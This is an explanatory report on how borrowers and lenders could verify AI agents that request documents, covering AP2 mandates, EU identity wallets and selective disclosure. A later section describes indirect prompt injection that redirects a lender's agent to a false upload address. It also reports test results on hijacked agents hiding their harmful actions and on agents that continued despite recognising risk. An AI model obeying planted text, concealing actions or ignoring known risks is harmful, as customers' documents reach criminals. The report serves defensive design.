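The most developed designs are for shopping. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove to a merchant what its user agreed to buy. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the proof consists of signed mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment. If the user is present, she approves the exact purchase. Otherwise, she approves an "open" mandate in advance that limits what the agent may buy. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a "closed" mandate for it with a key named in the open mandate. The merchant then checks that the closed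 mandate is within the open mandate's limits.

An example in AP2's *Agent Authorization* authorises an agent to buy one particular pair of trainers from one shop within an hour. It has nearly the same structure as the vendor's grant, which authorises a request for two particular documents from one borrower within a day. AP2 allows others to define new kinds of mandate, so someone could in principle write one for document requests.

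Several of its rules are worth copying. The screen where a user approves a mandate must not depend on an AI model, and where the agent's provider signs mandates for the user, the agent must have no access to the signing key. If the lender's vendor followed the same rule, an agent trying to fill an empty passport field couldn't sign a mandate for itself. Ordinary, predictable code must check the mandates, so that nobody can get an exception through persuasion. If a mandate contains a limit that the code doesn't recognise, the check fails.

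The merchant must also return a signed receipt, whether it accepts or refuses. If the borrower's app did the same, she and the lender would both have a record of what the agent asked for and what she sent.

AP2 wouldn't fit the lender's case without changes. The current version leaves out delegation from one agent to another. To prevent double purchases, it also bars an agent from reusing an open mandate unless the last attempt was refused, so a lender that wanted statements from 1,000 borrowers would need 1,000 mandates or a different rule. The biggest difference is that the borrower would have to do the checking. Merchants and card companies already run software that approves payments, and fraud costs them money, but the borrower has no such software unless her lender or her phone's maker provides it.

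Payment companies are turning these ideas into standards. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance. The alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is using it as a starting point. Mastercard contributed a companion design called Verifiable Intent. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 defines how a user's permission is created and shared, while Verifiable Intent provides evidence of that permission, which banks and merchants can check independently. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to show card companies what a consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

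Adoption has been slow. In July 2026, *AP2*, a guide to the protocol by the software vendor Lumar, described it as in "early pilots". Two draft proposals submitted to the IETF would apply beyond payments. Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, adds task limits and delegation chains to OAuth, and IETF's *Agent Authorization Envelope (AAE)* (2026) defines a signed statement of what an agent may do, under what limits and for how long. None of these efforts appears to give a customer a way to check an agent that phones her on a company's behalf.

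### Whether customers have to read the limits

The app-store experiment showed that people grow careless about permissions they see often, and South and colleagues warn of the same "prompt fatigue" when agents keep asking for approval. Bucci and colleagues describe how a suspicious user can start by giving an agent few permissions, get tired of its requests for more, and eventually grant it broad access to avoid further interruptions.

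The chain avoids most of this problem for the borrower, because her app compares the grants, so she never has to approve them. She only needs to see the result, such as "Your lender has asked for two bank statements and nothing else." This message would also help her notice if the agent asked aloud for a passport. No study appears to have tested whether customers notice when a caller asks for more than the screen shows. Research on missing security indicators suggests many wouldn't, so it would be safer for the lender to teach customers to send documents only through the upload page.

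Fatigue is more likely to affect the lender's staff. If agents often asked for permission to collect an extra document, the employees who approved these requests might start clicking "OK" without thinking. The chain would then include official permission to ask for the passport, and the request would pass every check. A lender could reduce this risk by keeping requests for unusual documents rare enough that staff consider each one properly.

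### How long a revoked grant keeps working

If the app checks grants against a signed list that it downloads regularly, it may miss a recent revocation. Blackburn and colleagues therefore limit how old the list may be. The app accepts it only if:

age of the list ≤ the smaller of the limit for this level of risk and the limit in the organisation's policy

Suppose the app can use a downloaded list for up to 60 minutes when handling a request for bank statements, but the lender's policy sets a limit of 15 minutes, so the smaller limit applies. If the app downloaded the list at 11:50 and the lender dismissed the vendor at noon, the app would keep accepting the vendor's agents until 12:05. In the worst case, where the app downloaded the list just before the dismissal, the delay would be 15 minutes.

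For high-risk transactions, including irreversible payments, Blackburn and colleagues require the checker to ask for the current status instead of relying on an old list. Sending a passport photo is irreversible too, so it should probably get the same treatment. If the server is down, the safe choice is to refuse the request, as Saavedra Martinez's prototype does whenever it can't confirm the status. A shop with a queue of customers could lose sales this way, but a mortgage file can usually wait an hour for a bank statement.

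Revocation stops new requests, but it can't retrieve documents that the vendor collected before the lender dismissed it. Where the borrower uploads documents matters more for limiting that risk than how quickly the lender revokes authorisation. If the borrower's statements went straight to the lender's app and the vendor never held copies, the lender would have much less to worry about.

### Permission without a good purpose

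Even a perfect chain can't show that a request is sensible or honest. Blackburn and colleagues list several risks that their protocol doesn't remove. Someone with real authority may have been deceived or be colluding with a criminal. An attacker may control a genuine agent that can still use its key. In each case the signatures are valid and the request is within the limits.

A dishonest manager at the lender could use this check to collect passports. The manager would add passports to the vendor's grant, every agent's request would pass, and the borrower's app would correctly show that her lender had authorised it. She might then be more willing to comply than if there had been no check. The app should therefore show "Your lender authorised this request" rather than "This request is safe", because the check only establishes authorisation.

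The chain would at least make it easier to find out who was responsible. Bucci and colleagues describe how each party can hold the next one to account. The borrower complains to the lender, the lender sees that the authority came from its grant to the vendor, and the vendor sees which agent used it. If that grant covered the passport, the lender is responsible. Bucci and colleagues add that the agent can never be the responsible party, since it may exist for only a few seconds and punishing it achieves nothing.

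The law may also protect the borrower when there is no chain. South and colleagues discuss the doctrine of apparent authority, under which an organisation can be responsible for something its agent did without permission, if a reasonable outsider would have thought it was permitted. How courts will apply this to AI agents is uncertain. In a case they cite, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its website's chatbot told a customer, and the judge disagreed. A borrower who sent a photo of her passport to the lender's real agent might have a similar argument for compensation, though it wouldn't get the photo back.

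## Proving that an organisation may ask for a particular document

In the overreaching call, every check described so far succeeds. The lender is real, the agent belongs to it, and someone at the lender approved the request for a passport. But the lender is only reviewing the borrower's monthly payment, which requires only her bank statements.

An organisation may ask for a document if the law or its dealings with the customer give it a good enough reason to do so at that moment. A signature can't prove that the organisation has such a reason. A digital identity wallet, an app that holds officially signed versions of documents such as an identity card, comes closer because it can require an organisation to declare in advance what it will ask for and why.

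### Duty, need and convenience

The clearest reason for requesting a document is a legal duty, such as the money-laundering rules behind the Australian "Verify your details" email. A lender may also need a document to fulfil an agreement, since it can't review a payment without knowing what the borrower earns and spends. Or it may ask for a document only because it would be convenient to have.

| Request | Reason | Is the lender entitled to it? |
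| --- | --- | --- |
| Passport, when she applies for the loan | Legal duty to check identity | To check it, but perhaps not to keep a copy |
| Two bank statements, for the payment review | The review can't go ahead without them | Yes |
| Twelve bank statements, for the same review | Two would do | To two |
| Passport, for the same review | It might be useful later | No |

A lender can be entitled to see a customer's passport in March but not in October. A duty to check someone's identity also doesn't necessarily require holding a picture of their passport. For example, US banks must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, but the rules let them verify these without documents.

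In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits firms to the personal data they need for a stated purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The limit applies even if the customer agrees to share more, so the borrower's agreement on the phone wouldn't entitle the lender to her passport. But she has no easy way of knowing what the lender needs.

### Making the requester go first

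When the borrower emails a photo of her passport, she proves her identity to someone who may not have proved theirs. With a digital identity wallet, the recipient proves its identity first. The most ambitious version is the European Digital Identity Wallet, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024) requires every member state to offer free to individuals. An organisation that wants data from wallets, called a relying party, must first register in the country where it is established.

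The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/848* (2025), which applies from 24 December 2026. The organisation has to list each use it intends to make of the wallet, with a description and the exact data it will request. A lender's entry might include these uses:

| Intended use | Data |
| --- | --- |
| Opening a mortgage account | Name, date of birth, address, document number |
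| Confirming identity before changing a loan | Name, date of birth |

Registration leads to one or two certificates. An access certificate proves which organisation is asking. A registration certificate lists its intended uses and the data it registered for each. If the lender later wanted to confirm the borrower's identity, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The lender's system sends her wallet a signed request with its certificates, the data it wants and a fresh random number.
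2. The wallet checks the signature and the access certificate.
3. It compares the requested data with the registration certificate.
4. It shows her who is asking and for what, and she accepts or declines.
5. If she accepts, it sends the data, along with a signature that covers the random number.

An AI agent could start this exchange, but the certificates identify the lender, not the agent. If a vendor handles wallet requests for the lender, the register also has to show that the vendor acts for the lender.

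The register could help even a borrower who has no wallet. Each country must publish its register online, with at least one website, phone number or email address for contacting each organisation about its registration. That would be a much safer place to find a lender's contact details than a search engine. She could also see whether the lender had told the authorities that it collects passport details.

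### What she sees, and what happens when a request goes too far

Each member state designs its own wallet screens. These can show information from the registration certificate, including a recognisable name for the organisation, a general purpose for the request and a link to the organisation's privacy policy. However, Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets*, found no plan to let websites explain in the wallet why they were making a particular request.

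Suppose the lender asks for her name, date of birth and portrait, but never registered that it would ask for the portrait. Zingg and colleagues expect the wallet to reject the request. The European Commission's regulation only obliges the wallet to inform her. *Who Assures the Verifier?* (Sokolov, 2026) reports that the Architecture and Reference Framework, the EU's technical blueprint for wallets, lets the wallet warn her, limit what she discloses or refuse the request.

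Even the warning depends on where she lives and where the lender is registered. Member states can choose whether to issue registration certificates. The Aptitude Consortium's *Implementation Profiles for the Trust Framework*, written for an EU pilot, likewise treats the certificate as optional and the signed register as the basic record of intended uses. Without a certificate, the wallet would have to look up the lender in the register to detect the extra portrait. The official sample wallet already checks registration certificates, according to *Clear Human Web* (2026).

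A registrar may suspend an organisation that asks for more than it registered, but must first weigh the disruption this would cause. A large lender with thousands of customers midway through applications is therefore unlikely to be suspended for asking for one extra field. Even after a suspension, the lender's certificates might keep working for about two days, because the registrar has up to 24 hours to tell the companies that issued them, and those companies have up to 24 hours after a revocation request to publish the revocation.

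The issuer of a document can also limit who may see it. *Self-Sovereign Identity and eIDAS 2.0* (2026) quotes a rule on "embedded disclosure policies", under which the wallet shows the user whether the requester has the issuer's permission to see a document. For example, a tax office could restrict an income certificate to licensed lenders. A licensed lender could still ask for the certificate without needing it.

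### Which countries have working wallets

Most Europeans can't use any of this yet. According to the tracker *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption*, Denmark, France and Italy are the only EU countries with a wallet in public use, and the EU's formal recognition of all three is pending. Denmark's app lacks some of the required functions, according to the tracker's October update.

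| Country | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Denmark, France, Italy | In public use, EU recognition pending |
| Austria, Cyprus, Germany, Ireland, Netherlands, Poland | Public trial |
| Romania | Reports conflict |
| Other EU countries | Closed trial |

*Europe's digital ID wallets move from pilots to public rollout* (Liang, 2026) reports that Romania launched an app called ROWallet in early September, but the tracker's latest entry for Romania, from August, shows a closed trial. *Affideresti tutta la tua identità digitale a un'unica app?* (Euronews, 2026) places Finland among the leaders with Italy and France, although the tracker lists Finland as being in a closed trial too.

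The deadline for all 27 countries is 24 December. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that 24 of them would miss it. By December, a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, expected practically every country to miss it, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). These forecasts may differ because an app can be in use before it is certified. The Commission is still working out the certification requirements. Germany's wallet, d-you, launches on 2 January with around 40 partners (Liang, *Germany unveils national EUDI wallet 'd-you'*, 2026).

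Lenders aren't ready either. Estonia expects a first version of its register around the turn of the year and is still developing its access certificates, according to *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, a page from the country's information system authority (RIA). Public services must accept wallets from the end of 2026, but banks and other large private firms don't have to until a year later.

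### Mobile driving licences and the OpenID protocol

A borrower in the US is more likely to have a mobile driving licence, which several states issue. The international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5 covers showing one in person. The other party's device, called a reader, sends the phone a list of the details it is requesting, each marked to show whether the other party intends to keep it. In reader authentication, the reader also signs the list and a record of the session, and attaches a certificate. The phone can then tell who is asking and that nobody has altered the list or copied it from another session.

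Every licence must be able to prove that it is genuine, but reader authentication, which proves who runs the reader, is optional. The standard therefore does more to protect a bar from fake licences than to protect a customer from someone posing as a bar. The mark about keeping data is only a promise, since the phone can't make the reader delete anything.

For requests over the internet, many wallets use OpenID for Verifiable Presentations, a protocol for asking a wallet for credentials. It requires a fresh random number in each request. It also lets the requester sign the request and attach evidence about itself, such as a registration certificate, but requires neither in every case. The EU's rules make some of these options compulsory:

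| Check | ISO/IEC 18013-5 | OpenID protocol | EU wallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the reply fresh? | Required | Required | Required |
| Who is asking? | Optional | Optional | Required |
| Did the requester register this data? | Not covered | Optional | Depends on the country |

A lender could therefore truthfully advertise that it uses "the OpenID standard" without proving to the borrower's wallet who it is, let alone what it may ask for.

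### Confirming an identity without a passport photo

Suppose the borrower wants to change her loan and the lender has to confirm her identity. A photo of her passport would give the lender her name and date of birth, but also her document number, her portrait and an image that a thief could reuse. With selective disclosure, her digital wallet sends only the details the lender needs, and the lender can still check that a government issued them.

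When the government issues her digital identity card, it combines each detail with a random value and hashes the result. It then signs the list of hashes. In this toy version the hashes are invented:

| Detail | Random value | Hash on the signed list | Does the lender receive the detail? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name | 41 | 17 | Yes |
| Date of birth | 92 | 63 | Yes |
| Document number | 30 | 58 | No |
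| Portrait | 77 | 24 | No |

Her wallet sends the lender all four hashes, the government's signature, and the details and random values from the first two rows. Suppose the government's public key is the pair 85 and 3, the whole list hashes to 6, and the signature is 56. The lender's software makes three checks:

1. It hashes her name with 41 and gets 17, then hashes her date of birth with 92 and gets 63. Both numbers are on the list, so the details are the ones the government signed.
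2. It hashes the list and gets 6, then calculates 56³ = 175,616 = 2,066 × 85 + 6. The remainder matches, so the list is genuine.
3. It verifies that her wallet signed the lender's fresh random number, using a key that the government tied to her card.

For the other two details, the lender sees only 58 and 24. The random values stop it working out the details from those numbers. A century contains only about 36,500 dates, so without a random value anyone could quickly hash every possible birthday and find the match. The random values used in practice are far too long to guess.

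The lender ends up with a confirmed name and date of birth but no passport image. Criminals who later steal its records can't use them to answer another firm's wallet request, because that firm will send a new random number. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* (2026) describes the same kind of signed challenge in the EU wallet. However, Zingg and colleagues point out that criminals could put the stolen details on a forged document and show it to a firm that still accepts photos.

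All this depends on the lender asking for little. If it had registered the portrait, the borrower could send that just as easily.

### What a wallet leaves out

The borrower's caller also asked for two bank statements, which the first EU wallets won't hold. The wallets start with identity documents. Countries plan to add others, but Latvia's list consists of documents such as driving licences and education records, and Ozols stressed that the wallet has nothing to do with money.

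Selective disclosure might be even more useful for bank statements than for passports. For a payment review, a lender may need only the borrower's monthly income and regular outgoings, but a statement also shows every shop, clinic and charity she paid. A bank could in principle sign those totals and let her share them without the rest of the statement. The lender would then have to check that the totals and the identity card belonged to the same person, which can be difficult because several people might pool their credentials to look like one. *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture* examines such attacks.

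Many customers won't have a wallet, and the law lets them refuse one. Zingg and colleagues note that other ways of proving identity must remain available. That is fair to people without a suitable phone, but lenders will need another method, and some will use photos. An impostor can then say, "The wallet isn't working today, so just text me a picture of your passport." The wallet offers no protection against this, because the request doesn't go through it. If a lender stopped using photos and checked customers without a wallet in a branch, its customers could treat any request for a picture as fraudulent.

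An impostor can also exploit a perfectly genuine wallet request:

1. The impostor starts a loan application in the borrower's name on a real lender's website.
2. The website produces a wallet request, as a link or a code to scan.
3. The impostor's agent phones her, claims that her file is incomplete and sends her the link.
4. Her wallet correctly shows the real lender's name, and she accepts.
5. The lender receives her details and attaches them to the impostor's application.

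The OpenID specification calls this attack session fixation. The criminal receives no document, but the lender now believes the criminal is the victim. Registration doesn't prevent this, because the lender is entitled to identify applicants. The victim's best defence is to accept only requests that she started herself, in the lender's own app or on its website.

This is how a wallet would deal with several requests the borrower might get:

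| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The lender asks for data it registered and needs | She sees the lender's name and can accept |
| The lender asks for data it didn't register | A warning or refusal, if the wallet can see the registration |
| The lender asks for data it registered but doesn't need | It looks the same as a proper request |
| An unregistered impostor sends a wallet request | The check of the access certificate fails |
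| An impostor passes on a real lender's request | She sees the real lender's name |
| An impostor asks for a photo | The wallet plays no part |

### Over-asking and approval by habit

The third row of that table is the overreaching call again, and critics of the EU's system have focused on it. Zingg and colleagues expect organisations to register more data than they need, much as websites claim too much in their privacy policies. They argue that nobody will be able to check what each website requires, because hundreds of thousands may register.

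Officials may be able to review whether each organisation needs the data it requests. If 200,000 organisations registered and an official spent half an hour on each, the work would take 100,000 hours, or about 56 years for one person. Spread across 27 countries, that is roughly two officials per country for a year. Ten times that effort would be expensive but still possible. The main obstacle seems to be that the European Commission didn't design registration for this kind of review. It wants the process automated where possible, and registrars must confirm that the information is accurate, not that a lender, for example, needs a portrait. In the regulation, "entitlement" means an organisation's role, such as "service provider", not a right to particular data.

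The regulation relies on transparency and later enforcement instead. Anyone can search the register, so a journalist or a rival could notice that one lender collects portraits and others don't. The regulation's preamble gives failure to minimise data as an example of grounds for suspension. This is a reasonable response to blatant over-asking by a well-known firm, but someone has to check the register, and enforcement comes after many customers have shared the data.

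Sokolov points out that registration also doesn't show what an organisation does with data once it has it. The lender could collect a date of birth to confirm identity and then use it for marketing. Sokolov proposes a receipt that would link the registered purpose, the software that made the check and the data the organisation later used. Three versions of the receipt software each processed 36 invented transactions and gave the expected answer in all 108 runs. That shows the rules are clear enough to program, but an organisation could still leave misuse out of its own records.

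If registrars don't catch organisations that ask for too much, customers have to, and the evidence that they will isn't encouraging. In a simulated study by Zingg and colleagues, 1,002 people decided whether to accept websites' requests for credentials. About 20% gave their official ID to news websites. About 31% agreed to share medical records with LinkedIn, though almost nobody in a separate survey of 1,035 people said they would. People are evidently more careful when asked what they would do than when responding to a request. Real users might do better, since the participants risked nothing and the study left out selective disclosure. They might also do worse if months of tapping "accept" make them pay less attention to requests.

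Showing a short expert recommendation beside the request cut mistakes from about 15% to about 7%, but it probably wouldn't help the borrower. The recommendations depend on the type of website and not on the task. Because banks have to check identities, the advice would be to share an ID with a bank that asks for one, even during a payment review that doesn't require it.

Digital rights groups fear more broadly that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). If the hashes in the toy example never changed, for instance, two firms could compare them and discover that they shared a customer, even if she had given neither her name. The EU's design addresses this by issuing each wallet a batch of cards with different values. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a wallet prove a fact without revealing the underlying signature, would offer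 stronger protection, but *Clear Human Web* found that the official sample wallet doesn't enable them. This hardly matters for the borrower's mortgage, because her lender has to know who she is.

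## Compromised agents, and customers' agents that answer requests

An agent can pass every check described so far and still send the borrower's documents to a criminal. In the hijacked call, the lender does want her two bank statements, but an outsider has changed only where they are sent.

### How planted text redirects an agent

The outsider could start by applying for a loan and uploading his bank statement. He hides an instruction among the transactions for any AI system that reads the file to give later customers a different upload address. When the lender's agent opens the file, its language model receives the lender's instructions and the file's contents as one stretch of text. The model has been trained to distinguish instructions from data and usually treats the hidden instruction as part of the document, but occasionally it follows it.

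The false address can reach the borrower only if it also outlasts the session in which the agent read it. An agent that starts each case afresh would lose it. But if the lender's agents share notes on how to handle uploads, the address could get into them, and every agent that consults the notes might pass it on. The borrower never sees the file, and the call she gets is genuine.

Researchers call this kind of prompt injection indirect because the instructions don't come from the person the agent works for. Greshake and colleagues helped to formalise the idea in 2023, according to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). A check for changes to the agent's program would miss the attack, because the program is still the one the lender installed. The integrity question is therefore much harder to settle with a credential than the organisation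 question.

### How often such attacks succeed

Dziemian and colleagues held a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it, so staff who relied on the hijacked agent's own account would have noticed nothing. About 3% of attempts succeeded, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contestants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so a real outsider would probably succeed less often per attempt. But successes continued at a steady rate throughout the competition.

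The same model can resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt 78.6% of attacks had succeeded (57.1% with safeguards). In the legal tasks of *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attack success rates ranged from 9.5% to 66.2% depending on the model and the software around it. One of the most effective attacks, switching the recipient of a confidential email, worked up to 88.2% of the time. This closely resembles the hijacked call, where the task looks normal and only the destination is wrong. Attacks planted in emails succeeded less often in *LivePI* (2026), between 2.0% and 20.0% of the time.

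Newer models resist prompt injection much better. Claude Opus 5 withstood all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's tests, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. However, a model with a true failure rate of 2.3% would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a later release, reports further improvement.

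Even a 2% rate could matter to a lender, because one success may redirect many customers. If an outsider submitted 50 false applications, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

This is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes the attempts are independent. If attempts against Opus 4.6 had been independent, a 17.8% success rate would have become a near certainty long before the 200th attempt. Still, a lender with thousands of applicants should plan for an attack to work occasionally.

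### Reliability is separate from identity

Knowing whose agent is calling tells the borrower little about whether it will behave as its operator intended. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, define reliability as assurance that an agent will stay within intended limits, and treat identity as a separate matter. They propose a standard document, a profile, that makes a testable claim about one agent as one firm has set it up. The claim has four parts, which for the borrower's caller might read:

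| Part of the claim | The lender's document agent |
| --- | --- |
| Autonomy | Calls borrowers without a person approving each call |
| Setting | Income reviews for existing mortgage customers |
| Actions | May read the borrower's file and contact her; may not move money or change permissions |
| Controls | Fixed upload page, access to one file at a time, a log of every action |

Each part implies a test that the agent can fail. To test the controls, the lender could put a harmless false address in a sample file and check whether it would have reached any customer. Hsu and colleagues set minimum conditions for issuing a profile, so an agent that failed a critical condition couldn't make up for it with a good average score.

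A profile also shows who did the testing. At level 1 the firm only describes its agent, at level 2 it runs its own tests, and at level 3 an independent assessor runs them. The overall level is the lowest of the four parts. If an assessor tested everything except the controls, which the lender only described, the overall level would be min(3, 3, 3, 1) = 1. This rule is sensible for prompt injection because the untested part could be the one that matters.

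The proposal is a working draft from September 2026, and its authors have not yet tried it on real deployments. It leaves cybersecurity to other frameworks. A profile describes the agent at the time of testing, so it couldn't show the borrower that someone had since hijacked the agent. A new model or tool can also invalidate the profile.

Checks made when an agent acts come closer to that. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a reference design called SAFR, which Hsu and colleagues describe. Before an agent acts, software checks its identity, its delegated authority, the firm's controls and the level of risk, then records the decision in a log that reveals tampering. By contrast, US banking agencies in April left AI agents out of their guidance on model risk and directed banks to their broader risk-management practices.

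### Limits outside the model

A lender can't be sure its agent will ignore every planted instruction, but it can limit in advance what the agent can do if it obeys one.

The upload address is the easiest thing to fix. The lender could give its agent a tool that only sends a standard reminder, with ordinary software filling in the address. Even if the planted text fooled the model, the tool would give it no field for a different address. If customers upload only inside their accounts, the reminder doesn't need a link. The agent could still say a false address aloud, but its words are text before the synthetic voice reads them, so software could block any sentence containing a web or email address.

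Narrow permissions limit how far the false address spreads. The agent that reads uploaded files shouldn't be able to edit the notes that calling agents use, and a calling agent needs only one borrower's file. But Hsu and colleagues warn that several agents can together carry out an action none could perform alone, so the lender also has to check what they pass to each other.

OpenAI uses a limit of this kind for web links. Its agents automatically fetch an address only if it already appears in an independent index of the public web, which makes it harder for an attacker to extract private data by putting it in an invented address. The rule doesn't show that a page is trustworthy, since a criminal's upload page can be public too. A lender can be much stricter, because its document agent needs only the lender's own pages.

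TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends requiring human approval for payments, data exports and other risky steps. Human approval would suit changes to the upload address, which should be rare enough that staff don't approve them out of habit. Hsu and colleagues would count human approval as a real control only if the records showed that reviewers took time and sometimes edited or rejected proposals. They also suggest inserting harmless but wrong proposals to test whether reviewers catch them.

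When these limits fail, the damage depends mostly on how long the lender takes to notice. Suppose its agents make 60 calls an hour and give out the false address on all of them:

| Time to notice | Time to revoke | Borrowers who hear the false address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 hours | 15 minutes | 60 × 8.25 = 495 |
| 8 hours | 1 minute | about 481 |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 60 × 1.25 = 75 |

Faster detection spares 420 borrowers, compared with 14 for faster revocation. An automatic alert for any unfamiliar address would therefore protect more borrowers than slightly faster revocation. The lender can also use the log to identify which borrowers to warn, provided the agent can't write to it or delete from it.

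### When the customer's own agent replies

The borrower may have an agent too. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots can act through the accounts their users connect, including email. If a request for two bank statements arrived in her inbox, her agent might find the files and send them before she read the message, so an impostor would only have to deceive the agent.

Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta designed its Muse agent on the assumption that it may be under attack. The agent runs in an isolated part of a dedicated computer and never has access to the user's real passwords. All its dealings with the outside world go through a separate component, the Sentinel, which it can't override. Meta offers up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user. Hiding a password protects an account, but the same method doesn't work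 for a bank statement, which is useful only if the agent can send the real document.

*Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in November researchers found a chain of flaws in Muse that could let one malicious web page expose a user's private chats. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes an earlier attack on ChatGPT by email. The email posed as part of a company's process for new employees and told the assistant to submit a name and address to an outside page. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails.

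### Tests against phishing pages and scam sites

No published test seems to cover requests to a personal agent for a passport scan or a bank statement. The closest evidence concerns passwords, personal details and payments.

*CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents invented passwords, identity records and financial details, and tested them on real and fake pages of 15 fictional services. When the user supplied a link and asked the agent to log in, the seven models tested leaked data to fake pages in 19.9% to 76.7% of cases. After logging in, agents also entered identity and financial details requested on follow-up pages. An impostor could ask for one more document in the same way.

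For those rates, the researchers counted the correct web address over an unencrypted connection as phishing, which is questionable. Claude Opus 4.8 leaked in 90.6% of such cases. Excluding them would lower its overall rate from 31.2% to about 23%, which is still high.

When the agents were only sorting an inbox, every model leaked less, and Opus 4.8 leaked in 1.8% of cases. But it left 88.3% of genuine requests unfinished. An agent like that would protect a borrower from most impostors, though she might miss her lender's deadline.

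The most demanding test was the software version of a separate-channel check. A phishing email referred to a task that was actually pending, and the agent had to ignore the link and log in at the true address. The models succeeded in 0% to 27.7% of cases. GPT-5-mini did best overall, succeeding 38.1% of the time when its records contained the full address and 17.3% when it had to work from an earlier email. A lender could help by giving customers' agents its upload address when the loan begins.

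In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and sent agents to run ordinary errands on them. The six models took the harmful final step on 11% to 35% of the sites. They did so in 28% of the scams involving payments but only 2% of those designed to obtain credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the failures, the agent had identified a specific risk but went ahead anyway, usually citing the user's request as its reason.

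GPT-5.6 Luna was tested in both studies. It fell for 6% of the credential-phishing sites in *ScamWorld* but leaked credentials in 49.9% of the directed logins in *CredLeakBench*. The tests differ in many ways, but the user's instructions probably explain much of the gap. In *CredLeakBench* the user had supplied the link and told the agent to sign in, and Ahmed and colleagues found that agents treat such links as already approved. A borrower who told her agent, "The lender just rang, send them what they need at this link," would recreate the conditions of the riskier test.

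It is unclear whether agents would guard documents as carefully as they guarded passwords in *ScamWorld* or as loosely as they did in *CredLeakBench*. Models' training data probably contains far more warnings about sharing passwords than about sharing bank statements, which people routinely send to lenders.

### What an agent does better and worse than a person

| | The borrower | Her agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
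| Signatures | Can't check one herself | Can run the check every time |
| Repeated requests | Grows less careful | Doesn't tire |
| Lookalike addresses | May miss a hyphen | Can compare every character |
| Hidden instructions | Usually never sees them | May obey them |
| Access to documents | Has to find each one | May be able to open all of them |

The first three advantages come from ordinary code, which the language model might not use. Ahmed and colleagues found that agents rarely verify a destination unless prompted. Wu and colleagues let two models consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 attempts. Giving GPT-5-mini the official address and telling it to compare the destination against it cut its leak rate from 71.9% to 22.4%. A few lines of code that refused every other address would have stopped nearly all the remaining leaks, except those over unencrypted connections, which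 need a second rule.

In a safer design, the model would find the statements, but code would control whether they are sent. The code would check the signed request and the grants that authorize it, compare the upload address with the one stored when the loan began, and ask the borrower to approve the transfer. The two agents would also communicate over a data connection, because an ordinary phone call can't carry the signatures they need to exchange.

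The borrower's approval would be the weakest part if she gave it several times a day. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that OpenAI's earlier ChatGPT agent asked users to confirm consequential actions but left them to decide what information to give it. The borrower could make that decision once by keeping her passport scan out of the accounts her agent can open.

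Planted text also threatens many customers at once, because a message that fools one copy of an agent may fool others, whereas an impostor has to persuade each person separately. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, some attack strategies worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models.

### What a signed record proves

If something goes wrong, the borrower will need to show what happened. Her app could keep the lender's signed request, along with a signed receipt for each file she uploads. How much these help depends on the case:

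| What happened | What her records show |
| --- | --- |
| A hijacked agent signed a request containing the false address | The lender's own key sent her there |
| A hijacked agent said the false address aloud | The lender's agent asked for the documents, but not where it told her to send them |
| An impostor called | Nothing from the lender |
| The lender received her files and later lost them | The lender had those exact files on that date |

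In the first case, the borrower couldn't have forged the request without the lender's key. The lender could argue that a thief had stolen the key, but it would then have to explain how, and why it hadn't already revoked it. In the second case, the borrower would need a recording of the call, which probably only the lender has.

The receipt would contain a hash of each file, so the lender couldn't later deny receiving it. The receipt wouldn't prove that the lender leaked the file, because a broker or another bank might hold the same statement. Writing the lender's name and the date across each copy would help trace a leak.

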